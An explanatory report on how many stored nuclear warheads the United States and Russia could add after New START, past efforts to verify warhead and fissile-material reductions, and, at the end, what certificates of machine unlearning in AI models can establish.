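The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, each with one warhead. If every missile could carry three, they would have room for 400 × (3 − 1) = 800 more warheads. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* estimates the whole stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 are deployed, leaving a reserve of about 1,930. This is more than the missiles would have room for, so the formula gives 800.

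The true figure is closer to 400. Only about half of the Minuteman missiles could take three warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, so there are about 400 free places. In addition, most of the reserve consists of submarine warheads and bomber weapons, which do not fit a Minuteman. The Air Force has up to 800 warheads that do, but 400 of them are already on missiles, which leaves up to 400 to add.

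Applying the formula to each carrier separately is therefore safer. The bomber figures below come from *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists. The free places are calculated from the capacity of each missile or aircraft.

| American carrier | Deployed now | In reserve | Free places | Can be added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III missiles in silos | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
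| Trident II missiles on submarines | 970 | 950 | 1,270 | 950 |
| B-2 and B-52H bombers | 300 | 480 | 924 | 480 |
| Total | 1,670 | 1,830 | 2,594 | 1,830 |

The United States could therefore slightly more than double its deployed strategic warheads, from about 1,670 to about 3,500. The remaining 200 warheads in the stockpile are shorter-range bombs, about half of them in Europe.

Official figures support these estimates. The US government put its stockpile at 3,748 warheads in September 2023. Its last New START declaration, for March 2023, listed 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers. About 42 of the 662 were bombers, which the treaty counted as one warhead each, so the missiles carried about 1,377 warheads, close to the table's estimate of 1,370.

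The submarine figure depends on the Navy loading more missiles as well as more warheads. Its submarines have 280 working launch tubes, but only 220 held missiles at the last count. Those 220 missiles could take 790 more warheads. To deploy the full reserve, the Navy would need another 20 missiles, each with eight warheads.

Every carrier in the table has at least as many free places as there are reserve warheads for it, so the number of warheads limits how large the deployed force could become. The case for destroying missiles was strongest when a country had more warheads than places to put them, but the United States now has more places than warheads. Destroying 300 of its reserve submarine warheads would shrink the largest force it could deploy by 300, while scrapping 20 launch tubes instead would leave that maximum unchanged.

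### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a free place as ready for use. However, at least some Minuteman missiles would first need a different payload bus, the part that carries and releases several warheads, according to *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, from the defence news site TWZ. START I's rule about replacing the Minuteman's platform may be part of the reason.

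The rule requiring new platforms destroyed no warheads, but it made putting them back on missiles slower. The United States insisted that START II not require new platforms, so the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies wanted a later treaty to apply the rule more widely. The Center expected the United States to object again because of the cost.

The formula also leaves out people and buildings. Crews have to open each silo, and specialists have to prepare each warhead. The same bases are due to replace the Minuteman with a new missile, the Sentinel, which is already years late. Dismantling rates at the Pantex plant give a rough idea of how far activity has fallen. The United States dismantled more than 1,000 warheads a year on average in the 1990s, but only 69 in 2023. Dismantling is a different job from upload, though, and a government in a hurry could move staff from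 one to the other.

The United States also plans to retire several hundred of the warheads in the reserve before 2030. It could in principle bring some retired warheads back, and the formula does not count those either.

New production would add little for years. Congress told the government to be making 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030, but Knox reports that officials no longer expect to meet that date. Even at that rate, it would take about 23 years to make as many cores as there are warheads in the strategic reserve. Because the United States kept old cores, it could go faster by reusing them.

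### How many warheads could Russia add?

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the Russian stockpile at about 4,400 warheads. About 1,796 are deployed strategic warheads, about 810 are strategic warheads in storage, and the rest are for shorter-range weapons. If these figures are right, Russia could deploy at most about 810 more strategic warheads from storage, an increase of about 45 percent.

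Some estimates are higher. The same survey mentions an increase of up to 60 percent, or nearly 1,080 warheads, but that percentage comes from a 2023 analysis. Knox gives 1,114, using 2025 estimates.

In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, published an estimate of the Russian arsenal, the first such number the US government had disclosed in more than three decades. It put the total at about 4,600 warheads, of which 2,600 were for strategic forces. If 1,796 of those are deployed, 804 are in storage. The lower figure is therefore better supported than the older ones, although the number deployed is still an outside estimate.

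Less information is available about the free places on Russia's missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that about 400 more warheads would fit on Russia's land-based missiles and 200 to 300 more on its submarines. Russian bombers could take hundreds. Together, these places probably outnumber Russia's stored strategic warheads, so here too the number of warheads would be the limit.

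All of this rests on old data, since Russia last declared its deployed force in September 2022, with 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. Some analysts Knox cites believe Russia could add thousands of warheads, partly because it still has a working production industry. In 2019 Robert Ashley, then head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, said Russia had "the capacity to process thousands of warheads annually", though the war in Ukraine may have reduced that capacity. Building new warheads would take longer than uploading existing ones, and the capacity to build them does not show that thousands of extra warheads already exist.

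### Weeks for bombers, years for silos

Knox gives a time for each American carrier:

| Carrier | Warheads added | Time | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 480 | Weeks | Special vehicles take the weapons from a depot in New Mexico to the bomber bases by normal procedures |
| Submarines | 950 | About six months | Submarines load extra warheads as their patrol schedule allows, until the reserve is used up |
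| Silo missiles | 400 | Several years | Existing facilities and staff do the work |

If work on all three started at once, the deployed force would rise from 1,670 warheads to about 2,150 within weeks, 3,100 after six months and 3,500 after several years.

In the bomber figure, "deployed" means stored at a bomber base, not loaded on an aircraft. American bombers have not stood on alert with nuclear weapons since 1992. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that crews could load the weapons already at the bases within days or weeks. Kristensen and colleagues give hours or days for Russian bombers. The estimates differ mainly because they assume the weapons start in different places, and a weapon in a bunker beside the runway can be loaded much sooner than one in a central depot.

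The fastest way to enlarge the force was to move weapons to the bases. New START would have allowed the United States to move all 480, because it counted each bomber as one warhead anyway.

The six months are plausible for submarines. American patrols last 77 days on average, so most submarines at sea would be back in port within about three months, and crews would then need time to handle the warheads. Kristensen and colleagues say only that a complete upload of Russian submarines could take months.

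Adding 950 warheads to the submarines is less plausible than the six-month timeline. If every missile carried eight warheads, a submarine could not fire fewer than eight at a time, and planners want smaller options. The Federation therefore expects a realistic submarine upload to add 400 to 500 warheads. On that estimate, the American force would have roughly 2,550 to 2,650 warheads after six months, instead of 3,100.

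Silo missiles are the slowest to refit in both countries. Kristensen and colleagues expect Russia to need several years to change the warheads on all its land-based missiles. To refit 200 Minuteman missiles in three years, American crews would have to finish more than one silo every week. Knox considers adding warheads to silo missiles the most dangerous option as well as the slowest. An attacker knows where the silos are, and each would hold more warheads, so both sides would have a stronger reason to fire first in a crisis.

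These analyses agree, but they are not independent. Knox uses the Federation's warhead counts and takes the times for submarines and silos from another analyst. The Federation's staff also wrote both of the 2026 surveys. Kristensen and colleagues warn that reports on Russian forces often repeat each other's numbers. Neither country has carried out an upload on this scale, so nobody has measured how long one takes. The Air Force occasionally launches a Minuteman with several unarmed re-entry vehicles. This is the best direct evidence, and it shows that the Air Force can still upload a single missile.

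### A Russian forecast from the 1990s

Russian specialists saw the problem long before New START. In the late 1990s, the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies examined START III, a treaty that the United States and Russia planned but never concluded. The Center estimated that if the treaty did nothing more than limit each side to 1,500 weapons, the American "breakout potential", or ability to expand quickly beyond the limit, would be 3,300 to 4,100 weapons.

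The Center attributed more than 2,000 of these weapons to the B-1B bomber, which has since lost its nuclear role. Without the B-1B, the Center's estimate drops to about 1,300 to 2,100, and the present calculation gives 1,830. The agreement is partly luck, because the American force has changed a great deal since the 1990s, but the Center was right that a limit on deployed weapons would allow a large and rapid increase.

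The Center was also right about the MX, whose destruction the two countries had argued over. It suspected that the United States would scrap the missile, keep its warheads and put one on each Minuteman III. The Air Force retired the MX in 2005. It then moved about 200 of the missile's W87 warheads to the Minuteman, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* (2026), to keep the MX's higher accuracy and better chance of destroying hardened targets.

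Each Minuteman still carries only one warhead, so the transfer did not increase the number deployed, but it made the older missile more capable and freed more W78s, the Minuteman's previous warhead, for storage. The United States would use W78s to put three warheads on a missile. So the warheads of a missile that START I counted as eliminated now arm about half of the American silo force, and they probably helped to create the reserve for the other half.

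### Sealed tubes and missing switches

Conversion is the weakest way to remove a weapon from a treaty's count, because the owner alters the weapon but keeps it. Crews eliminated a bomber under START I by cutting it apart, whereas technicians converted a B-52H under New START by removing a switch and a connection box.

The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons, finishing by March 2017. Thirty of them are still in the active fleet, ten are in long-term storage, and one was lost in an accident, according to Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*. That leaves 46 of the 76 active B-52Hs with a nuclear role. (Treaty data from 2022 gave 42.)

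A 2018 Russian letter quoted by TWZ lists the changes the Americans made to the B-52s. They removed the "nuclear code enabling switch" and its connection box, fitted a plate to block the place where the switch had been, took off some cable connectors and capped the wires. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, thinks the wiring is probably still there and that crews could put the parts back without much trouble. The Air Force estimated that restoring some 30 aircraft would cost $4.5 million, or about $150,000 each (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, disagreed and said it would cost "a great deal of money". The official estimate is more specific, but the Air Force has not yet had to test it.

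The submarine conversions followed the same pattern. The 14 Ohio-class submarines each had 24 missile tubes, and the Navy disabled four on each to meet the treaty's limits. It sealed the tubes and removed some internal parts, according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean For America’s*. If reopened, the 56 tubes could hold 448 warheads.

On 5 February 2018, the day the treaty's limits took effect, Russia told the United States that it "cannot confirm" that the converted submarines and bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Russian inspectors could see that the Americans had followed the procedure, but not that its effects would last. The Center had similarly complained in the 1990s that 93 B-1Bs converted for conventional missions still had their nuclear guidance equipment and the fittings that held the weapons.

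Russia had its own reasons to criticise the treaty, but American officers have since supported its point that the conversions could be reversed. Brian Knight, a manager in the Air Force's B-52 programme, said of the reconversion, "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy." Gunzinger called the original conversion "a hedge against future uncertainty". This does not show that the United States broke the treaty, since Russia had no right to refuse the American method.

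Reversing the conversions would let the United States spread its weapons across more bombers and submarine missile tubes, but it would not add warheads. If all 76 B-52Hs had a nuclear role, they would have room for 1,520 cruise missiles, up from 920, but the Air Force has only about 500 nuclear cruise missiles for them. The Navy already has more working tubes than it needs for its submarine warheads.

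This will change for submarines as the new Columbia class replaces the Ohio class. Twelve Columbias with 16 tubes each would have room for 1,536 warheads, fewer than the 1,920 now assigned to submarines. The Pentagon is considering three more submarines, which would raise the capacity to 1,920.

### What has happened since February 2026

The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use "if directed by the president" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the silo missiles and bombers, told TWZ that it had the capability and training to put several warheads on the Minuteman and to give the whole B-52 fleet a nuclear role if the president ordered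 it.

Section 1626 of the defence act for 2025 gives the Secretary of the Air Force the authority to reconvert the B-52 bombers but leaves the decision to the administration. If the Air Force uses that authority, it has to start within 30 days of the treaty's end and finish by 31 December 2029. Some accounts say Congress has ordered the reconversion. Scappatura and Tanter call it "Congressionally-mandated" in their introduction, but their own reading of the law contradicts this.

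| Step | Authorised | Funded | Done by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the nuclear role of 30 B-52Hs | Yes, since December 2024, but not compulsory | Only a cost estimate is public | No sign of it |
| Reopen four tubes on each submarine | Yes, from 1 March 2026 | $62 million, in a law of July 2025 | No sign of it; 20 missiles per submarine |
| Put more warheads on Minuteman III | Only if the president orders it | No separate sum is public | No sign of it; one warhead per missile |

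The last column relies on the Arms Control Association's May 2026 fact sheet, which describes all three forces as they were before the treaty expired. No order to carry out any of the three steps has become public since then. The Federation of American Scientists expects the submarine work to meet strong opposition inside the government and to take months or years.

The lack of news is better evidence that bombers have not been returned to the nuclear role than that missiles have not been given more warheads. A nuclear-capable B-52H has a small fin on each side of its rear fuselage, so outside observers can identify these aircraft and would probably notice if their number grew. A Minuteman with three warheads looks the same from above as one with a single warhead, and Global Strike Command says it will not comment on how it arms its forces.

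Russia is even harder to check. Its promise to keep to the old limits began as Putin's offer in September 2025 to do so for one year after the treaty ended. Neither side has inspected the other's bases under the treaty since before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The US State Department judged that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024, but had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above it. So American intelligence can apparently detect a large upload but not a small one.

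The two governments came close to an informal arrangement. In early February, their negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed keeping to the limits for six months, according to the news site Axios, and the Kremlin confirmed that the talks had taken place. But the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that on 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said, "I know of no such agreement". Yeaw also rejected Putin's offer and called New START a "bad deal".

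Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, had advised the Senate to accept the offer. She feared that if the United States started to upload warheads, Russia would do the same and get ahead. According to published figures, the United States could add about twice as many warheads as Russia, so her argument depends on Russia adding them faster. Russia has the more active warhead industry, while the American plants and crews are already struggling to replace their old missiles and submarines.

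Little changed after that. In July, Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the treaty's end on Washington's declared readiness to use its spare nuclear capacity, according to the Russian state media outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not talking and that Moscow saw no point in proposing anything new (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

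The Shenzhen summit in November also produced no understanding on upload. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with what the three leaders had signed, according to The Korea Times. By December 2026 the United States and Russia had no public agreement, formal or informal, to leave their stored warheads where they were. Russia's own promise runs only until February 2027, and Putin has said he will then consider whether to renew it.

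## What was done to bring warheads and fissile material under inspection?

The US Senate tried to bring stored warheads into arms control in 1992, two years before START I entered into force. Its Foreign Relations Committee adopted a condition proposed by Senator Joseph Biden, reproduced in the hearing record of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In connection with "any further agreement reducing strategic offensive arms", the president had to seek an arrangement for monitoring the number of nuclear weapons in each side's stockpile and the "location and inventory of facilities" that could produce or process significant amounts of fissile material. The methods would include mutual inspections and data exchanges.

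The full Senate kept the condition when it consented to START I on 1 October 1992. That day, Bush (1992) praised the treaty in *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* for cutting strategic weapons by about 40 percent.

The condition only required the president to "seek" an arrangement. Frank von Hippel pointed to that word to reassure Senator John Warner, who worried that the condition might delay START II. Von Hippel also told the senators that the condition covered the fissile material held at the plants, but the text mentions only an inventory of the plants themselves. On a literal reading, a list of the plants would have been enough.

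Russia was willing to go further. In February 1992 its foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, had proposed that all nuclear powers exchange figures on their weapons and fissile material, and data on the sites where they stored and dismantled warheads. The Bush administration did not accept the proposal, and START II, signed three months after the Senate's vote, did not require any such exchange.

One obstacle was that the United States wanted to reuse its own material. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, American money helped Russia move, store and dismantle its weapons. The aid required the American president to certify that Russia was committed to keeping material from the destroyed weapons out of new ones. The United States made no matching promise. Von Hippel thought this imbalance would cause trouble for President Yeltsin, whose opponents already accused him of disarming unilaterally. He also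 thought the United States did not need the option of reuse, since the planned cuts could free the material from about 15,000 American warheads.

By 1995 Jesse Helms, who had complained in 1988 that the INF Treaty did not require the warheads to be destroyed, was chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) estimated that Russia might hold 900 tons of weapons-grade material, a stock that was growing as warheads returned from Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

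The committee encouraged the administration to keep talking to Russia about dismantlement. But it expected the United States to keep about 8,500 warheads under a treaty that limited deployed warheads to 3,500, and it wanted the Minuteman's old multiple-warhead platforms kept in storage. Wanting such a large reserve gave the United States little reason to open it to inspection.

### The promise at Helsinki

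On 21 March 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki on the outline of START III, which would limit each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. The treaty would also include measures on the "transparency of strategic nuclear warhead inventories" and on destroying strategic warheads, according to the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997). These measures were meant to make deep cuts irreversible, including "prevention of a rapid increase in the number of warheads" through upload.

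The commitment covered only strategic warheads. Experts would "explore", as separate issues, possible measures for shorter-range weapons and sea-launched cruise missiles. The two sides would "consider" transparency in nuclear materials.

After the summit, American officials were still developing options for what inspectors would do and had made no decisions, according to a government statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Hadley (1998), at Sandia National Laboratories, compared how English and Russian arms control texts, including the Helsinki statement, used the word "warhead" and found that the definitions differed. This mattered because START I had used warheads only as a unit for counting, while a treaty on destroying them would have had to specify the physical object.

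START III failed because talks were to begin once START II entered into force, under the Helsinki statement, and START II never did. The Russian parliament delayed its approval until 2000 and tied it to the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. When the United States left that treaty in 2002, Russia abandoned START II, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts. The promise to destroy warheads therefore lapsed over a dispute about missile defence, before the two countries had tested whether they could agree on how to do it.

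### The Trilateral Initiative

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material to check that countries do not turn it into weapons. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began work on a way for the agency to inspect material from dismantled weapons too. The work lasted six years, and *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference paper, counts 98 meetings and other events in that time.

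The United States had already placed 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium under IAEA inspection in 1993, but it could withdraw them at any time. Under the new system, each country would choose what to submit but could not withdraw it later. According to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), the system would accept material in classified forms because converting all of it to unclassified forms first could take decades, and inspections that started so late would be of little use.

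The negotiators considered four levels of verification, which Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, describes:

- Level 1: accept only unclassified material
- Level 2: accept material in classified forms, without checking whether it is a warhead or part of one
- Level 3: confirm that the object is a warhead or a particular component, including the model
- Level 4: start earlier, when the warhead comes off its missile or during later steps of dismantlement

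They chose level 2, an attribute check behind an information barrier. It would show the inspector that a sealed container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, but not whether the plutonium had ever been in a warhead. Level 3 would have shown both, but it raised much greater security concerns and required trusted reference warheads.

After the first check, the container would stay sealed until it went to a building where workers would remove the plutonium's secret properties. Inspectors would monitor everything that entered or left the building and measure the plutonium again when it came out, this time by ordinary methods. Once a year they would enter under restrictions to confirm that no components were piling up inside and that nobody had made a hidden opening.

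The working group provisionally assumed that inspectors had to be able to detect a loss of 1 percent of the monitored stock, because it judged that a diversion of that size could be strategically important. For a stock of 34 tonnes of plutonium, 1 percent is 340 kilograms, enough for 85 devices at 4 kilograms each. If someone had emptied one in a hundred containers in a large store, inspectors would have to check about 300 at random for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

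An allowance of eighty-five devices would be absurd for a country that had promised to have none, but it is easier to defend between two countries with thousands of warheads each. Shea draws the same contrast with ordinary IAEA inspections, which aim to stop a country from acquiring even one weapon.

By November 2001 the two governments were close to agreeing on a model contract, with storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States as likely places to start. But the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme that included the initiative, and President Putin's government was less interested than Yeltsin's had been. In 2002 the parties declared the work a success and ended it. Each country was then supposed to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but those talks never took place, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*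 (2014), an account by the Vienna research centre VCDNP of a seminar with two former participants.

The working group's final report was too optimistic in finding no technical problem that would prevent inspections. The inspected country had to build the instruments, and the IAEA had no settled way to check that they gave true readings. In 2001 Shea called this the agency's hardest task, and in 2014 he still listed it as unresolved. This problem did not cause the collapse, though. Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that any nuclear-armed state could still take up the framework and complete the details.

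### Weapons uranium becomes reactor fuel

The most successful programme was a commercial deal. Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested in 1991 that the United States buy uranium from Russian weapons and use it as fuel in power stations. The two governments signed the agreement in February 1993, and the first shipment was in 1995, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013). By the end of 2013, Russia had diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and shipped all the resulting fuel material to the United States.

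Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) describes the process:

1. Weapon parts arrived in sealed containers from the dismantlement plants.
2. Workers cut the metal into shavings and burned them to make uranium oxide.
3. They turned the oxide into a gas, uranium hexafluoride.
4. They mixed this gas, about 90 percent uranium-235, with gas that was only 1.5 percent uranium-235.
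5. The product, with 5 percent uranium-235 or less, went to the United States to be made into fuel.

World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* gives the total product as 15,259 tonnes. Blending therefore turned each kilogram of weapons uranium into about 30 kilograms of product, with a calculated average of about 4.4 percent uranium-235.

A stored component can be used again as soon as its owner takes it out of storage. Blended uranium, as von Hippel had told the Senate, must first go back through an enrichment plant, because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are the same element and chemistry cannot separate them. The US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, wrote that diluted material "can no longer be used for nuclear weapons", but a country with enrichment plants could enrich it again.

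Dilution alone left Russia, which has some of the largest enrichment plants in the world, with less than a fifth of the enrichment work it would have faced starting from natural uranium. Making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium takes about 193 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Making the same kilogram by splitting the blended 4.4 percent material back into its two original parts takes about 36.

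Shipping the fuel abroad and burning it did much more. Russia could not re-enrich uranium that was inside an American reactor.

### What the monitors could establish

American monitors needed to watch the blending because a Russian plant could otherwise have enriched natural uranium to 4.4 percent, sold that, and kept the weapons uranium.

American monitors put seals on containers, copied accounting records and watched workers burn the uranium shavings. They also watched Russian technicians use portable detectors to measure the strength of gamma rays from uranium-235, which shows the level of enrichment. From 1999, instruments fixed to the pipes continuously monitored the flow and enrichment of the uranium gas.

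GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that, in the early years, American officials could be confident that the three blending plants were diluting weapons-grade uranium, but not yet highly confident that all the fuel they had bought came from it. Only one of the three plants had continuous monitoring equipment, which was installed two years late and was not yet in routine use. About a third of the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 had left its plant before monitoring began there. The US government had accepted this to get the material out of Russia quickly. The gap looks small now, since a third of the first 51 tonnes of weapons uranium is about 17 tonnes, or 3 to 4 percent of the final 500.

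Money helped. Russia accepted stricter measures in 1996 in return for an advance payment of $100 million.

The monitors never entered the plants where Russia took its warheads apart. They first saw the uranium as weapon parts in sealed containers, so they could not tell whether a part had recently come out of a warhead or had been stored for years as a spare. In 1998 the US Energy Secretary proposed access to dismantlement, but GAO reported a year later that there had been no progress. GAO's assessment of whether the monitoring showed that the uranium came from dismantled weapons appears only in the classified version of its report.

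Public statements were more confident. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden* (2013) said the fuel had been "blended down from 20,000 Russian nuclear warheads". Nobody counted the warheads; 20,000 is 500 tonnes divided by 25 kilograms, the average the US Energy Department had used to convert the first 51 tonnes into 2,040 warheads. Lawrence Livermore also wrote that the programme, which it helped to run, had assured both governments of the uranium's origin, but the laboratory's description of the monitoring starts with the sealed containers.

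Wherever the parts came from, the sale removed 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium from Russia's stock. That was about 40 percent of the estimated 1,270 tonnes of highly enriched uranium Russia had in 1994. About 770 tonnes remained, not all of it in weapons or suitable for them.

The sale also counted as a reduction only if Russia was not making more highly enriched uranium, and American sources disagreed about whether it was. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee said in 1995 that Russia was still producing it. GAO cited an estimate by the US government's energy statistics agency that production for defence had stopped after 1988. The second source is later and more specific, and probably right.

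### Plutonium had no buyer

The plutonium agreement went badly. In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, mainly by mixing it with uranium to make reactor fuel, but nobody wanted to buy the fuel. Shea reported in 2001 that the work would cost about $6.6 billion in the United States and $2 billion in Russia, and processing and irradiating the plutonium would take about 20 years. He also thought the negotiations drew political attention away from the Trilateral Initiative.

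The two countries revised the agreement in 2010 but later disagreed about how to dispose of the plutonium. The American fuel factory ran far over budget, so the Obama administration proposed mixing the plutonium with other materials and burying it deep underground in New Mexico. In 2016 Putin objected that the United States could dig it up and recover it for weapons. Burning the plutonium in a reactor would have changed its mix of isotopes and left the rest inside highly radioactive spent fuel. Buried plutonium would have still been weapons-grade, and chemists could have purified it.

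He was right about the chemistry, though recovering tonnes of material from a deep repository would be slow and hard to hide. Russia suspended the agreement that October and made political demands, including an end to American sanctions. In October 2025 Putin signed a law withdrawing from it, so the 34 tonnes on the Russian side are under no international obligation of this kind.

### South Africa disarmed first and explained later

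South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before it admitted inspectors. It had built six devices from highly enriched uranium and had parts for a seventh. In 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed. Workers took the devices apart, melted down the uranium components and destroyed the design documents. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and IAEA inspectors arrived that autumn. De Klerk did not publicly disclose the weapons until March 1993.

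Foreign inspectors never saw a South African warhead, so they could not authenticate one or follow its dismantlement. They had uranium metal, a closed enrichment plant and the plant's operating records. They used the records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and compared that with the amount South Africa had declared. The first calculations left some uranium-235 unaccounted for. The inspectors narrowed the gap by re-examining the records and the plant's waste, and the IAEA concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

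South Africa kept the uranium under IAEA safeguards. It later used some to make medical isotopes and turned down American requests to give up the rest. Outside estimates put the remainder at a little over 200 kilograms, enough for several devices. The inspections would reveal a return to weapons, but South Africa still has the material.

### Proving that nothing is missing

South Africa could make a convincing case that it had declared everything, because its programme was small, it had made the uranium for its weapons at one plant, and its government wanted to be believed and let inspectors visit undeclared sites. South Africa had also promised to keep no weapons, so any warhead found would have been a violation.

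The same percentage error in reconstructing past production would leave far more material unaccounted for in Russia or the United States than in a small programme. Suppose a small programme has made 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can reconstruct its production to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is 5 kilograms, too little for a bomb of the South African type. Russia made about 1,400 tonnes, so an uncertainty of 1 percent would be 14 tonnes, enough for 560 warheads at 25 kilograms each. Records of decades of rushed military production are unlikely to be accurate to within 1 percent.

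Besides using old production records, von Hippel had several suggestions for narrowing the gap:

- Compare the declared stocks with what intelligence agencies observed at the time.
- Examine shut-down plants for physical traces of how much they made, which he called "nuclear archeology".
- Allow challenge inspections, to check that warheads are absent from places where a country has declared none.
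- Take a sample of warheads through dismantlement and measure the recovered material as one total, which tests the declared total without revealing what is in any single warhead.

He also wanted the figures exchanged early. Once a government has declared its numbers, later governments can hide less, because any false figures must be consistent with the earlier declarations. Concealment is still possible, but inspectors who know a country's declared warheads and material can at least isolate them from any hidden stock, so that the hidden stock cannot draw on them for parts.

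### How irreversible is irreversible?

These documents use "irreversible" in different senses. In the Trilateral Initiative, irreversibility was a legal condition, since a state could not withdraw material it had submitted. In the uranium agreement it was a physical one. At Helsinki it was a goal that the presidents wanted measures to "promote". These measures would have made rearmament slower, more expensive or easier to notice, to very different degrees, but not impossible.

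| Where the material is | What the owner must do to have a usable weapon | What others could notice |
|---|---|---|
| In a warhead in a national depot | Move it and mount it | Little, for missiles in silos |
| In a component in a national store | Build a new warhead around it | Activity at an assembly plant, which may look routine |
| In a component under permanent IAEA seal | Break the seals, then build a warhead | Broken seals or expelled inspectors |
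| Blended into reactor fuel, still in the country | Enrich the uranium again, then build a warhead | Changes at an enrichment plant, if inspectors visit it |
| Burned in a foreign reactor | Start again with other uranium | A large diversion of enrichment capacity |

The obstacles also depend on who has the material. Von Hippel pointed out in 1992 that even a country as rich as Iraq had found it extremely difficult to build an enrichment plant. Blending is close to permanent for a thief or a government without such a plant, but it mostly just delays Russia.

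Because American power stations burned the fuel made from Russia's 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, Russia would need roughly five times as much enrichment work to replace it as if it had kept the blended product. Assume Russia's capacity is 25 million separative work units a year, which is close to common estimates. Re-enriching the blended product would have taken about 18 million units, or some nine months of its entire industry. Replacing the 500 tonnes from natural uranium would take about 96 million units, or nearly four years. During that time Russia would have to rearrange its plants to make weapons-grade material and stop supplying its reactor customers, who would notice the missed deliveries.

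## What does an unlearning certificate vouch for?

The inspection report on a destroyed SS-20 covered one agreed procedure, but a statement that a model has "unlearned" something can mean any of four things.

| Claim | What the auditor examines | Who can do it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain data no longer influence the model | The unlearning algorithm and a mathematical proof about it | A specialist who knows how the developer trained the model | The model knows the same things from other data |
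| The developer carried out an agreed procedure | Training records, or a cryptographic proof of the computation | An auditor with access to the records or the proof | The procedure was weak, or the developer kept a copy of the old model |
| The model fails tests on a topic | Its answers | Anyone who can send it questions | Other questions would bring out the knowledge |
| The model lacks a capability | Everything skilled testers can get it to do | Testers with full access, including the weights | Better testers, or more time, would succeed |

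The claim that a text no longer influences a model is separate from the claim that the model can't answer questions about the text's subject, and either can be true without the other. Suppose a publisher asks a developer to remove an atlas from a model's training data. If the developer retrains the model without it, the atlas no longer influences the model, but the model will still name Paris as the capital of France because thousands of other texts mention it. If the developer instead trains the existing model to refuse questions about France, the model will fail a test on French geography even though the atlas helped to shape its weights.

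### Data that no longer influence the model

The claim about influence has a precise mathematical form, which Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call certified removal. Training involves chance, since developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the data. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce different models, so the definition compares probabilities. For every set T of possible models, it requires:

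e^(−ε) ≤ P(the unlearned model is in T) / P(the retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

The retrained model never saw the deleted example. If ε is 0, unlearning and retraining must be equally likely to produce any given kind of model, which full retraining achieves automatically. If ε is 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 1.105. If retraining would produce a kind of model 10 percent of the time, unlearning must then produce it between about 9 and 11 percent of the time.

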